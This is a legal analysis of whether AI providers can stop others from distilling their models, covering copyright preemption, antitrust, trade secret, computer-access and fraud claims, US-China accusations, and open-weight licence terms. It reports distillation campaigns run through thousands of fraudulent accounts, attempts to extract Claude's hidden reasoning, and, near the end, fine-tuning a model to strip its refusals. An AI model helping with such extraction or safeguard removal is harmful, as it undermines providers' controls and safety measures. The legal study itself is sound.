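Copyright law can preempt one rule in a provider's terms but not another. Suppose a provider sues one customer for training a rival assistant on its model's answers and another for using such answers to run a disinformation campaign. Neither disputes having agreed to the terms.

Under *ProCD*, the provider would probably defeat an express preemption defence in both suits, because each customer made a promise. The *Genius* approach is much worse for the training ban, because the first customer copied answers and used them to make something new, and a copyright owner's rights cover exactly those acts. The provider could argue that training a rival is a use, not just copying, or that the clause applies only to competitors. But Genius also objected to how Google used the text, and lost business because of that use.

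The training ban is no more likely to survive conflict preemption if other judges adopt Judge Alsup's reasoning. It gives the provider control over text that copyright does not protect, and it prevents the customer from relying on fair use. It also restricts users even though the provider has told them they own the output. Henderson and Lemley also cite a 1988 Fifth Circuit decision about decompiling, which means reconstructing readable code from finished software. The court held that copyright law preempted a state statute that would have let a software company forbid customers to decompile its program. Distillation is a less direct way to learn from a finished product, but the policy argument is similar.

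The provider can argue that *Bright Data* is different because X displayed its posts to the public, while an assistant writes each answer for one customer who has accepted the terms. A judge might decide that refusing to supply text for a certain purpose does not remove anything from the public domain. The argument is reasonable for answers that a distiller collects through its own accounts. It is much weaker for chats that users have published, but in that case the provider seldom has a contract with the developer anyway.

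The disinformation ban is different because the provider's complaint is mainly about deception, not copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that feeds social media posts into ChatGPT and posts the replies to mislead real users. Newspapers blame OpenAI for the campaign, and OpenAI sues the group. The group has copied and displayed text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favours preemption. But OpenAI could argue that the harm comes from the deception and would be the same if the group had written every word itself.

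Henderson and Lemley draw an analogy to a case against Abercrombie & Fitch. The clothing company used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign, named them and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit allowed the surfers' claim over their likenesses because the company had done more than republish a photograph. A judge could similarly treat using text to deceive voters as more than republishing it.

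The analogy is imperfect because the surfers were defending a right in their own identities, while OpenAI would be enforcing a promise about someone else's speech. A ban based only on the customer's intentions might also fail, since courts have held that intent does not change the nature of a claim. The ban would probably be safer if it also covered actual deception or impersonation.

Conflict preemption is also less likely to defeat the disinformation ban. Copyright law has no policy of helping people deceive one another, and a ban on deception resembles the privacy laws that Judge Alsup was willing to exempt from preemption. Henderson and Lemley nevertheless warn that judges could treat even responsible-use terms as a private copyright system. Their example is an old term in which Midjourney, an image company, threatened to recover its losses from users who knowingly infringed other people's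 intellectual property. Although the term reads like a rule about responsible use, a suit under it would depend on copying and so closely resemble the one in *Genius*.

Copyright law is more likely to override an AI provider's ban on training models on its outputs than to override its rules on harmful use. Even if those rules survive, they do not bind the customers of a rival that has trained its own model on the outputs.

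### Choosing customers and restraining rivals

Developers can also object that an output-training clause suppresses competition. US antitrust law, however, generally lets a company choose its customers. In 2020, a federal trial judge rejected the analytics company hiQ's argument that LinkedIn was breaking that law by denying it access to public profiles. OpenAI may refuse to sell to a rival laboratory on the same principle.

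Courts are more suspicious when a company agrees to deal only if the customer promises not to compete. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better access to its data to companies that signed non-competition agreements. A clause against training on outputs could have a similar effect, because the provider sells to everyone but restrains customers who might become rivals, including those who would have competed using only answers they had paid for.

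*Bright Data* is also a test of this objection. *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Bright Data added antitrust claims against X in December 2024. X replied that it did not have to give rivals a "free ride" on its platform (Eslinger, *X Says It Doesn't Owe Rivals 'Free Ride' In Data Scraping Row*, 2025). Judge Alsup let most of the claims proceed in April 2025. They included an allegation that X had used anticompetitive data practices to boost xAI and Grok, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025).

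X asked for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes X as complaining that a straightforward case had turned into "sprawling antitrust litigation". The April ruling means only that Bright Data's allegations were plausible enough to pursue, and Bright Data would still have to prove them to win.

A distiller that challenged the restriction under competition law would usually have to show that the provider had considerable power in some market. This would be difficult because a developer whom Anthropic turns away can often buy answers from another company or download an open-weight model. Most commercial providers have similar clauses, which makes the restriction more serious for developers, but similar conduct without an agreement between the companies is not normally illegal.

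Providers can also argue that the clause encourages investment. Training a leading model is expensive, and a company may spend less on it if rivals can cheaply reproduce the model's abilities. This free-riding argument is strongest against a rival that distils a whole range of abilities, and weaker against a customer who pays for a few thousand answers to train a small specialised model, particularly if the clause covers models that compete only slightly with the provider's.

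Copyright misuse is a related defence. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's licence forbade customers to develop competing programs for 99 years, and the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce its copyright. In 1999 the Fifth Circuit applied the defence against a maker of telephone equipment that licensed its software only for use with its own hardware. Both companies had tried to use a copyright to control products it didn't cover. An AI provider that bans rival models is doing something similar. But misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, and a provider that owns no copyright in its outputs will sue for breach of contract instead, so the defence may not apply.

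The provider can also reply more simply that *ProCD* enforced a restriction on commercial use that protected the seller's prices. Courts that follow *ProCD* are likely to enforce clauses that restrict training on outputs unless the developer can prove an antitrust violation or persuade them to consider conflict preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect most such restrictions on competition to fail, but their prediction depends on courts moving further towards *Genius* and *Bright Data*.

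### Fair use for providers, a ban for everyone else

Most leading providers trained their models on other people's writing without asking permission. OpenAI defends this as fair use on its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, while its terms forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs. Critics say these two positions are obviously inconsistent.

The US government has supported the providers' view of their own training. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view, in the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the brief as only advisory and as apparently the first federal intervention in the lawsuits over AI training.

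The Department's brief (reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026) relies on distinguishing training a model from using it. The Department argued that training is "exceedingly transformative" because the developer copies articles to teach a model patterns of language, not to give readers another copy. Copying during training does not show the articles to the public. If the finished model reproduces an article, a court can deal with that output separately. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), Sag judged the Department's argument mostly right.

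The Department also rejected the argument that training harms authors by filling the market with competing works. The judge in an earlier case against Meta had accepted that argument in principle, and the Copyright Office seemed to endorse a similar one in its May 2025 report on AI training. The Department replied that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't shield a whole genre from competition. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and the Department argued that by the judge's logic she would have owed him money for everything she later published.

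The brief does not mention distillation, but its reasoning could be used against a provider that wants to stop it. Training a student model to compete with its teacher without reproducing the teacher's answers is roughly what the Department says OpenAI may do to newspapers. The newspapers are in a stronger position than the provider because they own copyright in their articles. The Department also warned that licensing fees could leave AI training to the largest technology companies. Bans on training with outputs could similarly keep out small developers.

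Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, extends the charge of inconsistency to the US government. Eight days after the filing, US security agencies issued an advisory against Chinese distillation. She argues that the government can't treat training on the world's writing as fair use while treating training on American models' outputs as an attack.

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but it does not oblige anyone to supply text or excuse obtaining it by fraud. A laboratory that opens accounts under false names uses deception to get text, unlike a crawler reading a public web page. A provider can consistently maintain both that developers may learn from any text they have lawfully obtained and that it may choose whom to serve. The Department left room for this position when it noted in a footnote that publishers can sell AI developers special access to paywalled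 and real-time material whether or not training is fair use.

This answer justifies only some of the terms' restrictions. It supports closing a distiller's account, and perhaps suing over the false names. It doesn't justify objecting to a developer who trains on chats that users have posted publicly, because that developer is doing what the provider did. It also doesn't fully justify enforcing the clause against an honest customer who pays for answers and later trains a rival model on them. Against that customer, the provider is using its contract to forbid what might otherwise be fair use, and Judge Alsup held X's claims preempted partly because X was doing the same.

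The answer also assumes that the provider respected other companies' terms when it collected its own training data. Reddit alleges that Anthropic ignored its user agreement and its robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid, while publicly claiming to honour such files. No court has yet decided whether that is true. Anthropic argues in its defence that copyright law preempts, or overrides, Reddit's user agreement. If the California courts agree, developers who distil Claude will be able to cite the ruling against Anthropic's own terms, whether or not Reddit's allegation is true.

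## Other legal claims and the record of enforcement

A provider can also sue under laws that bind people who never accepted its terms. Such a claim would be most useful against a developer that bought access through a reseller or got the model's outputs from somebody else. However, most of these laws concern how a person obtained something, so they help against a developer that lied to get an account but do little against one that downloaded a collection of shared chats.

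### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

To win under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a provider must show that it had information that was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect that information, and that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. The Act treats misrepresentation as improper but permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made.

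Providers keep their weights and training methods secret, but a distiller receives only the model's answers, which the provider sells to anyone with an account. For this reason, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed. The provider's best argument is that coordinated false accounts let a distiller learn far more about a model than any ordinary customer could.

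*Compulife v. Newman* gives that argument some support. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance premiums, and its competitors used a bot to collect quotes in bulk from its public website. The Eleventh Circuit held that collecting quotes on that scale might be an improper way to take a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could argue the same about millions of chatbot answers. However, Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so collecting enough of them reproduced it. A language model composes each answer on request, so there is no stored collection to reproduce. Sokhansanj notes that Compulife also alleged that software code was copied.

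A provider's hidden reasoning text is a better candidate for a trade secret. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. If a distiller obtained the hidden text itself, the provider could at least show that it had tried to conceal it. That argument does not cover reasoning that Claude makes up afterwards, which is an ordinary output.

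Providers' terms often forbid reverse engineering, and a provider might argue that a customer who breaks this rule loses the defence. But the Act's list of improper means refers to breaking a duty of secrecy, and customers who are allowed to publish the answers they receive have no such duty.

Providers may still want to bring a trade secret claim because it can reach people who got the information from someone else. Someone who acquires a trade secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that another person took it improperly. A developer that bought stolen training methods could not defend itself by saying it had never signed anything. For a model's ordinary answers, though, the provider would first have to persuade a judge that there was a secret.

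### Computer access after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Some courts used to apply it to people who had only broken an organisation's rules on using its computers, but the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. His department forbade this, but his login gave him access to the database, so the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, whatever his reason for searching.

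A distiller with an ordinary account is in a similar position. It is allowed to ask Claude questions, but it breaks the terms by how it uses the answers. The provider has a stronger case if it has closed the account and the distiller returns under another name. Sokhansanj notes that in *United States v. Cuomo* the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a state website to extract protected records. In an older Ninth Circuit case that is closer to distillation, Power Ventures had collected Facebook data with users' permission. It became liable under the Act when it continued after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses.

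A provider that suspects a particular developer could therefore withdraw the developer's permission to use the service by letter and block its known accounts. Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China might have a similar effect without a letter. But the Court in *Van Buren* left open whether a written rule alone can make access unauthorised or whether a technical barrier is also required.

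A private claimant usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in a year, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion. Anthropic could probably meet that threshold with the cost of its engineers' time alone. Its larger complaint is that a competitor gained a better model, which is a different kind of loss from the cost of finding and removing an intruder.

### The DMCA

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A DMCA claim is attractive because the claimant can seek $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 16 million exchanges as a separate act, the minimum would be $3.2 billion.

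An anti-circumvention claim is difficult because a model's answers are probably not copyrighted works. A provider could argue that its accounts control access to its copyrighted software, but chatbot customers never see that software. Courts have also interpreted "circumvent" narrowly. In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that logging in with someone else's password was not circumvention, because the person had used the password system as designed instead of breaking it.

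OpenAI has benefited from a narrow interpretation of the DMCA's ban on circumvention. The publisher Ziff Davis complained that OpenAI had crawled its websites despite their robots.txt files. According to Sookman, Judge Sidney Stein ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that this did not violate the ban. A distiller that ignored only a written restriction could cite that ruling against OpenAI.

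### False names and induced breaches

Fraud is a better fit for the campaigns that providers describe. The provider must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important, and that the provider relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A company that registers under invented names has made false statements. Copyright law is also less likely to override the claim, because the provider is complaining about a lie.

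The provider would have to connect the lie to the developer. If a reseller opened the accounts, the developer may never have told the provider anything, and the provider must show that the reseller acted on the developer's behalf. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to describe an alleged fraud in detail at the start of the case. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, which would help considerably. Still, a distiller could point out that it paid full price for every answer and that the sign-up page accepted any name without checking it.

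Interference with contract applies more directly to a developer that never accepted the terms. The provider must show that the developer knowingly and intentionally caused someone else to break a contract with the provider, and that the provider suffered a loss. A developer that pays a reseller to supply Claude in a country where Anthropic forbids it may well have done this. The claim fails against a developer that finds a schoolteacher's chat online, because the developer did not persuade the teacher to post it.

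### Britain and China

UK copyright law could in principle give a provider the property right that it lacks in the United States. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a work's creation as its author. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, an English judge decided that this person was the programmer of a pool video game, not the player whose shots produced the images.

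A provider could claim copyright in a model's answers by comparing its engineers to the programmer of a video game. If the argument succeeded, copyright would bind third parties who copied the answers, including dataset hosts and developers. But a person who writes a long prompt contributes more than a player who aims a cue in a pool video game, and judges may also find that text without a human author fails the modern test of originality. OpenAI would face a simpler obstacle because it assigns its rights in each answer to the user. In December 2024 the UK government began consulting on whether to abolish copyright protection for computer-generated works.

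China's law against unfair competition doesn't require the claimant to own a copyright. Since October 2025 it has forbidden businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Chinese courts have protected trained models under the same law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, against a competitor whose cartoon photo effect ran on a model that closely matched the structure and parameters of Douyin's own.

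The Douyin case is only a partial precedent because distillation does not reproduce a model's structure or parameters. Still, an American provider might in theory have a better claim in China than in the United States. But Anthropic would have trouble proving that it had lost customers in China, where it refuses to sell, and would be asking a Chinese court to accept an allegation that the Chinese government denies.

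### Ordering a developer to delete its model

Neither damages nor a ban on further access would affect a finished student model, so a provider that wins on any of these grounds may also ask a judge to order the model deleted. Deletion would end the model's use but would not give the provider any control over how a model behaves.

In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo app, settled a consumer protection case with the US Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A provider suing on its own behalf would have to convince a judge that money was inadequate and that destroying the model was proportionate. The Copyright Act lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, but a provider that owns no copyright cannot seek that remedy.

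Proportionality may be the main difficulty. The disputed answers could be a small part of the student model's training data, and engineers cannot simply isolate their effect among billions of parameters. A judge might instead order the developer to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it trained on those answers. This would cost less than starting again and preserve the developer's own work. Neither order would bind third parties who had already downloaded the finished model.

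Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations against Chinese companies alongside the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. That settlement required Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files, but not its models.

### *Fastcase v. Alexi*

A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., may show how a court treats a request to destroy model weights. In 2021, Fastcase, a legal publisher now owned by the software company Clio, licensed its database of US court decisions to Alexi, a legal AI company in Toronto. The licence limited the data to "internal research purposes" and forbade commercial or competing uses. Fastcase sued in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a rival research service. According to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, Fastcase is seeking an injunction, damages, Alexi's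 profits and the destruction of the trained data and model weights.

Fastcase's lawsuit resembles a distillation dispute because nobody owns copyright in the text of court decisions. The law firm Proskauer points out that Fastcase brought no copyright claim and relied on contract, trademark and trade secret law. Its alleged secret is the way it organised and tagged the decisions. An AI provider would struggle to make the same trade secret claim about its answers, because it doesn't arrange them in a confidential collection.

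Alexi's defence resembles one that a developer accused of breaking an output-training clause might raise. LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High Stakes Fight* (2026) describes Alexi's argument that "commercial purposes" cannot include every paid product, since Fastcase knew from the beginning that it was licensing data to a business. Alexi also says the two companies do not compete, because Fastcase lets users search court decisions while Alexi writes analysis. It argues that Fastcase's definition would make almost any legal research service a forbidden competitor, and that Fastcase has not shown that it lost a single subscriber.

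Alexi has also made its own interference claim, alleging that Clio and its subsidiary vLex pushed Fastcase to end the licence because the contract gave any buyer of Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's whole archive without restrictions. Fastcase replies that its motives are irrelevant if Alexi broke the contract and failed to remedy the breach.

In December 2025 the court refused Alexi's request for an emergency order restoring its access to updates, finding the alleged harm too speculative. Both sides then asked Judge Richard Leon to decide the main contract questions without a trial, and he scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026. He does not appear to have ruled on those requests by early December.

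Even if Fastcase wins, the court might not decide what happens to the model's weights. The filings are heavily redacted, and the arguments LawNext could report from them mostly concern Alexi's customer-facing service and its display of full court decisions. A judge could find that these broke the licence without deciding whether training did, and could then order changes to Alexi's product but not to the model. Fastcase also has advantages that most providers would lack, including a negotiated contract with an identified company and a defendant that is taking part in the case.

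### Accusations in place of lawsuits

No AI provider appears to have sued another developer over distillation by early December 2026. Providers have instead published accusations and asked governments to act.

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to Congress accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. Later that month Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic described its evidence against each company but did not publish the logs.

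| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of software tools | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
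| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba.

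Distance helps explain why no lawsuits followed. An American court could rule against a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, but the provider would have to get the company's records out of China, and then collect any damages or have the model deleted there. Wherever the company was based, a provider that sued would also risk a ruling that its training ban was unenforceable, and might have to disclose how it had collected its own training data.

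xAI has not been sued over distillation, although its founder admitted in court to distilling OpenAI's models. Distance does not explain this, because xAI is an American company. *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), published in June by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, relayed press reports that xAI had also trained coding models on Claude's answers. According to those reports, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and intermediaries after Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic may have a fairly good computer-access claim against xAI. But Anthropic has agreed to obtain computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's parent, and might not want to sue a supplier it depends on.

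### From terms of use to national security

The US government took up the providers' complaint in spring 2026. On 23 April, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate defences. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported. China's embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

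The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. US officials threatened investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) dismissed the accusations as lacking evidence or a legal basis. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese models.

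The ministry argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones to depend on distilling them. If Anthropic's account is accurate, MiniMax changed targets within a day, which weakens that argument. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. That is very little time to build a large model from nothing, but it could be enough to collect another model's answers and use them in the final stages of training.

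On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American developers to improve detection, alter responses to suspected distillers and share intelligence.

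CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the agencies' further allegations that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, and that DeepSeek used versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, as well as Grok 4, to create training data for R1 and another model. The original R1 cannot have learned from Grok 4, which xAI released about six months later, so part of that allegation must concern later versions. DeepSeek's statement that it added no synthetic data covers only R1's base model, not the later stages of training.

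China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

The terms of use have been more useful to the US government than to the providers' lawyers. The agencies wrote that the Chinese companies' methods of access were "consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give such violations greater legal weight. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* explains that officials would identify and publicly list foreign companies that carried out "model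 extraction attacks". A committee would then vote on restricting their access to American exports, and the president could block their assets.

The bill's definition of an attack relies heavily on violations of terms of service, and the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the definition is too broad. The objection is reasonable, because providers write those terms and can change them. If one provider bans all training on its outputs and another bans only training competing models, the same conduct by a foreign company could count as an attack on the first but not the second. Sokhansanj similarly warns that calling every violation of the terms theft would leave the concept of theft without a limit.

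Sanctions would avoid the problem of privity, since the government can forbid American companies to supply a developer that never accepted any provider's terms. They would not help OpenAI against an American distiller such as xAI. The government had also made little use of its existing powers. The Commerce Department can put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. By mid-2026 it had made no additions since October 2025, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that Washington was holding off on listing DeepSeek while it weighed the risks to trade. In its September reply, China's ministry still treated measures against the accused companies as a possibility.

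### How much distillation contributes

The case for sanctions depends partly on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. The American agencies described distillation as the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Anthropic says these companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security published an argument that distillation threatens the economic basis of America's lead in AI and could pass advanced capabilities to the Chinese military.

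Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows enough to say this. DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, yet Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek may have been doing no more than other AI companies do, and that distillation may mainly help smaller models or marginally improve large ones.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect on a model, however. At an assumed average of 2,000 tokens each, the roughly 16.5 million exchanges in Anthropic's report would total 33 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the base model for V3. But developers use far less text in the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes using about 800,000 examples for one such stage, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could matter a good deal.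 Anthropic could also count only the traffic it had detected on its own service.

The R1 paper contains more direct evidence from an experiment in which DeepSeek distilled its own model. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on those 800,000 examples, and it solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, it solved 47%. Distillation clearly helped the small model, but the experiment doesn't show how much a developer near the frontier would gain from distilling a rival's slightly better model. DeepSeek's researchers thought that further advances might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

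Computing power also limits what Chinese developers can do. Lawfare attributed a long delay in DeepSeek's V4 model to a failed attempt to train it on Huawei's chips, after which the company went back to Nvidia's. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper's sources considered the crackdown on distillation a threat as well. The effects of the chip curbs and the crackdown are hard to separate, because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects, and good answers may reduce the computing it needs to reach a given level of skill.

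Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, measure whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. In the meantime, Sokhansanj recommends acting against false accounts and letting providers share information about them without fear of antitrust claims.

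## Open-weight licences that try to reach distilled models

A developer can distil an open-weight model without an account with the provider. It downloads the weights, runs the model on its own computers and generates as many answers as it can afford. The provider cannot cut off the developer's access. It also cannot see the prompts, as Meta acknowledges in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for Llama users. The provider's rules therefore depend on the licence that comes with the download, and a few of these licences extend to models trained on the outputs.

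### What the licences require

Meta's early Llama licences banned using Llama's outputs to train other models, but Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Google's terms for Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models, allow such training but apply use restrictions to the resulting model, as do the best-known Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL as extending open-source licences with bans on uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Many AI developers have adopted MIT and Apache 2.0, which are permissive software licences. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, a coding model it released on 1 December 2026, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) examines.

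| Licence | Training another model on outputs | What the licence asks of that model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Banned, except to improve the same Llama model or its derivatives | Nothing further |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed | A name beginning with "Llama", if the developer releases it |
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Allowed | Google's use restrictions, if the developer meant it to perform like Gemma |
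| RAIL, as used for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion | Allowed | The licence's use restrictions, on much the same test |
| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Nothing |
| Amazon Ergo | No rule | Nothing express |

The Llama 2 licence, as worded on Meta's download page, barred people from using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". Unlike most commercial providers' clauses, this one was not limited to competitors. A university that used Llama 2 to write practice questions for its own small language model would have broken this clause.

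The clause in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* replaced the ban with a requirement to start the new model's name with "Llama". The requirement applies only if the developer distributes the model or makes it available, so a company that keeps its student model in-house doesn't have to follow it. In an example from Meta's FAQ, a developer uses the largest Llama 3.1 model to write a synthetic dataset, trains its own model on the data and names that model "Llama Xxxx".

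According to the same FAQ, the developer doesn't have to display the words "Built with Llama", because a model trained this way may not be based on Llama or incorporate it. If so, Meta's acceptable use policy, which covers the use of Llama itself, probably doesn't apply to the student either. For example, the policy forbids using Llama to manage a city's electricity grid, but an operator could probably use "Llama Xxxx" for this without breaking the policy, even though the model's name carries Meta's brand.

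Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* define a "Model Derivative" to include any model made by transferring patterns of Gemma's weights or output so that it performs similarly to Gemma. The definition expressly mentions training on synthetic data. Whoever holds a derivative must follow Google's list of prohibited uses, which Google may update. Outputs are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* contain the same definition for its medical models.

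BigScience, the research collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022, used an almost identical definition in its RAIL licence before Google did. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion image generator has it too. But RAIL is a family of licences whose drafters can choose their own restrictions, so a developer cannot tell from the label alone whether a particular licence covers distillation.

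The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't restrict how a work is used. They require people who redistribute it to include the licence text and preserve copyright notices, but these requirements don't apply to a student model that contains none of the original files. When DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, it explicitly told developers that they could distil it.

### The newest releases

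Google has since dropped its own clause, releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in spring 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as a way to encourage the people who had already made more than 100,000 variants of earlier Gemma models. The old terms still cover those earlier models, but a developer can avoid them by distilling Gemma 4 instead of Gemma 3, which will probably also produce a better student model.

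Meta has released open-weight models under both permissive and custom licences. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its own Muse model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Meta controlled both the teacher and the student, so it could have restricted how Glimmer was used, but it chose a licence with no use restrictions. Two months later, it released a much larger model with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model has a custom licence, labelled "muse-model-license" on Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a copy converted for ordinary computers.

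Amazon's licence for Ergo is more restrictive than Apache 2.0, but it does not obviously cover distillation. Anyone may modify, share or sell the model if they include the licence with every copy, and Amazon's acceptable use policy always applies. The licence also forbids people to deliberately circumvent the model's safeguards or use Ergo to reconstruct its training data. Fine-tuning Ergo until it stops refusing requests therefore breaks the licence. KIberblick found no rule on whether Ergo's outputs may train other models, so someone who deletes the refusals from Ergo's answers and trains a different model on the rest is probably not in breach.

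### A flow-down clause, link by link

A provider has no contract with people who receive a model from someone else. A flow-down clause, such as the one in the Gemma terms, is meant to solve this by requiring each recipient to impose the provider's restrictions on the next.

Suppose a start-up downloads Gemma 3, has it summarise 50,000 letters from tenants to landlords, and trains a student model to write similar summaries. The start-up accepted Google's terms by using Gemma, and the student counts as a derivative under them. The start-up must follow the use restrictions, but it has nobody to pass them on to while it keeps the student to itself.

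The start-up then sells the student to a software company. The start-up must write Google's use restrictions into the sales contract as an enforceable provision, tell the buyer about them and hand over a copy of Google's terms. It must also mark any files it has modified and include a short notice file naming the terms. It may add its own conditions if they don't conflict with Google's. If the start-up had kept the student on its own servers and sold access through an API, this would still have counted as distribution under Google's terms, but the notice file would not have been required.

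The software company wants a model small enough for a phone, so it trains a second student on the first one's summaries. Google probably meant to cover this model too, since it defines "Output" to include whatever a derivative produces. But a derivative must also have been trained to perform like Gemma. The software company may never have tried Gemma and wants only to match the product it bought from the start-up, so it could plausibly argue that its phone model is not a derivative.

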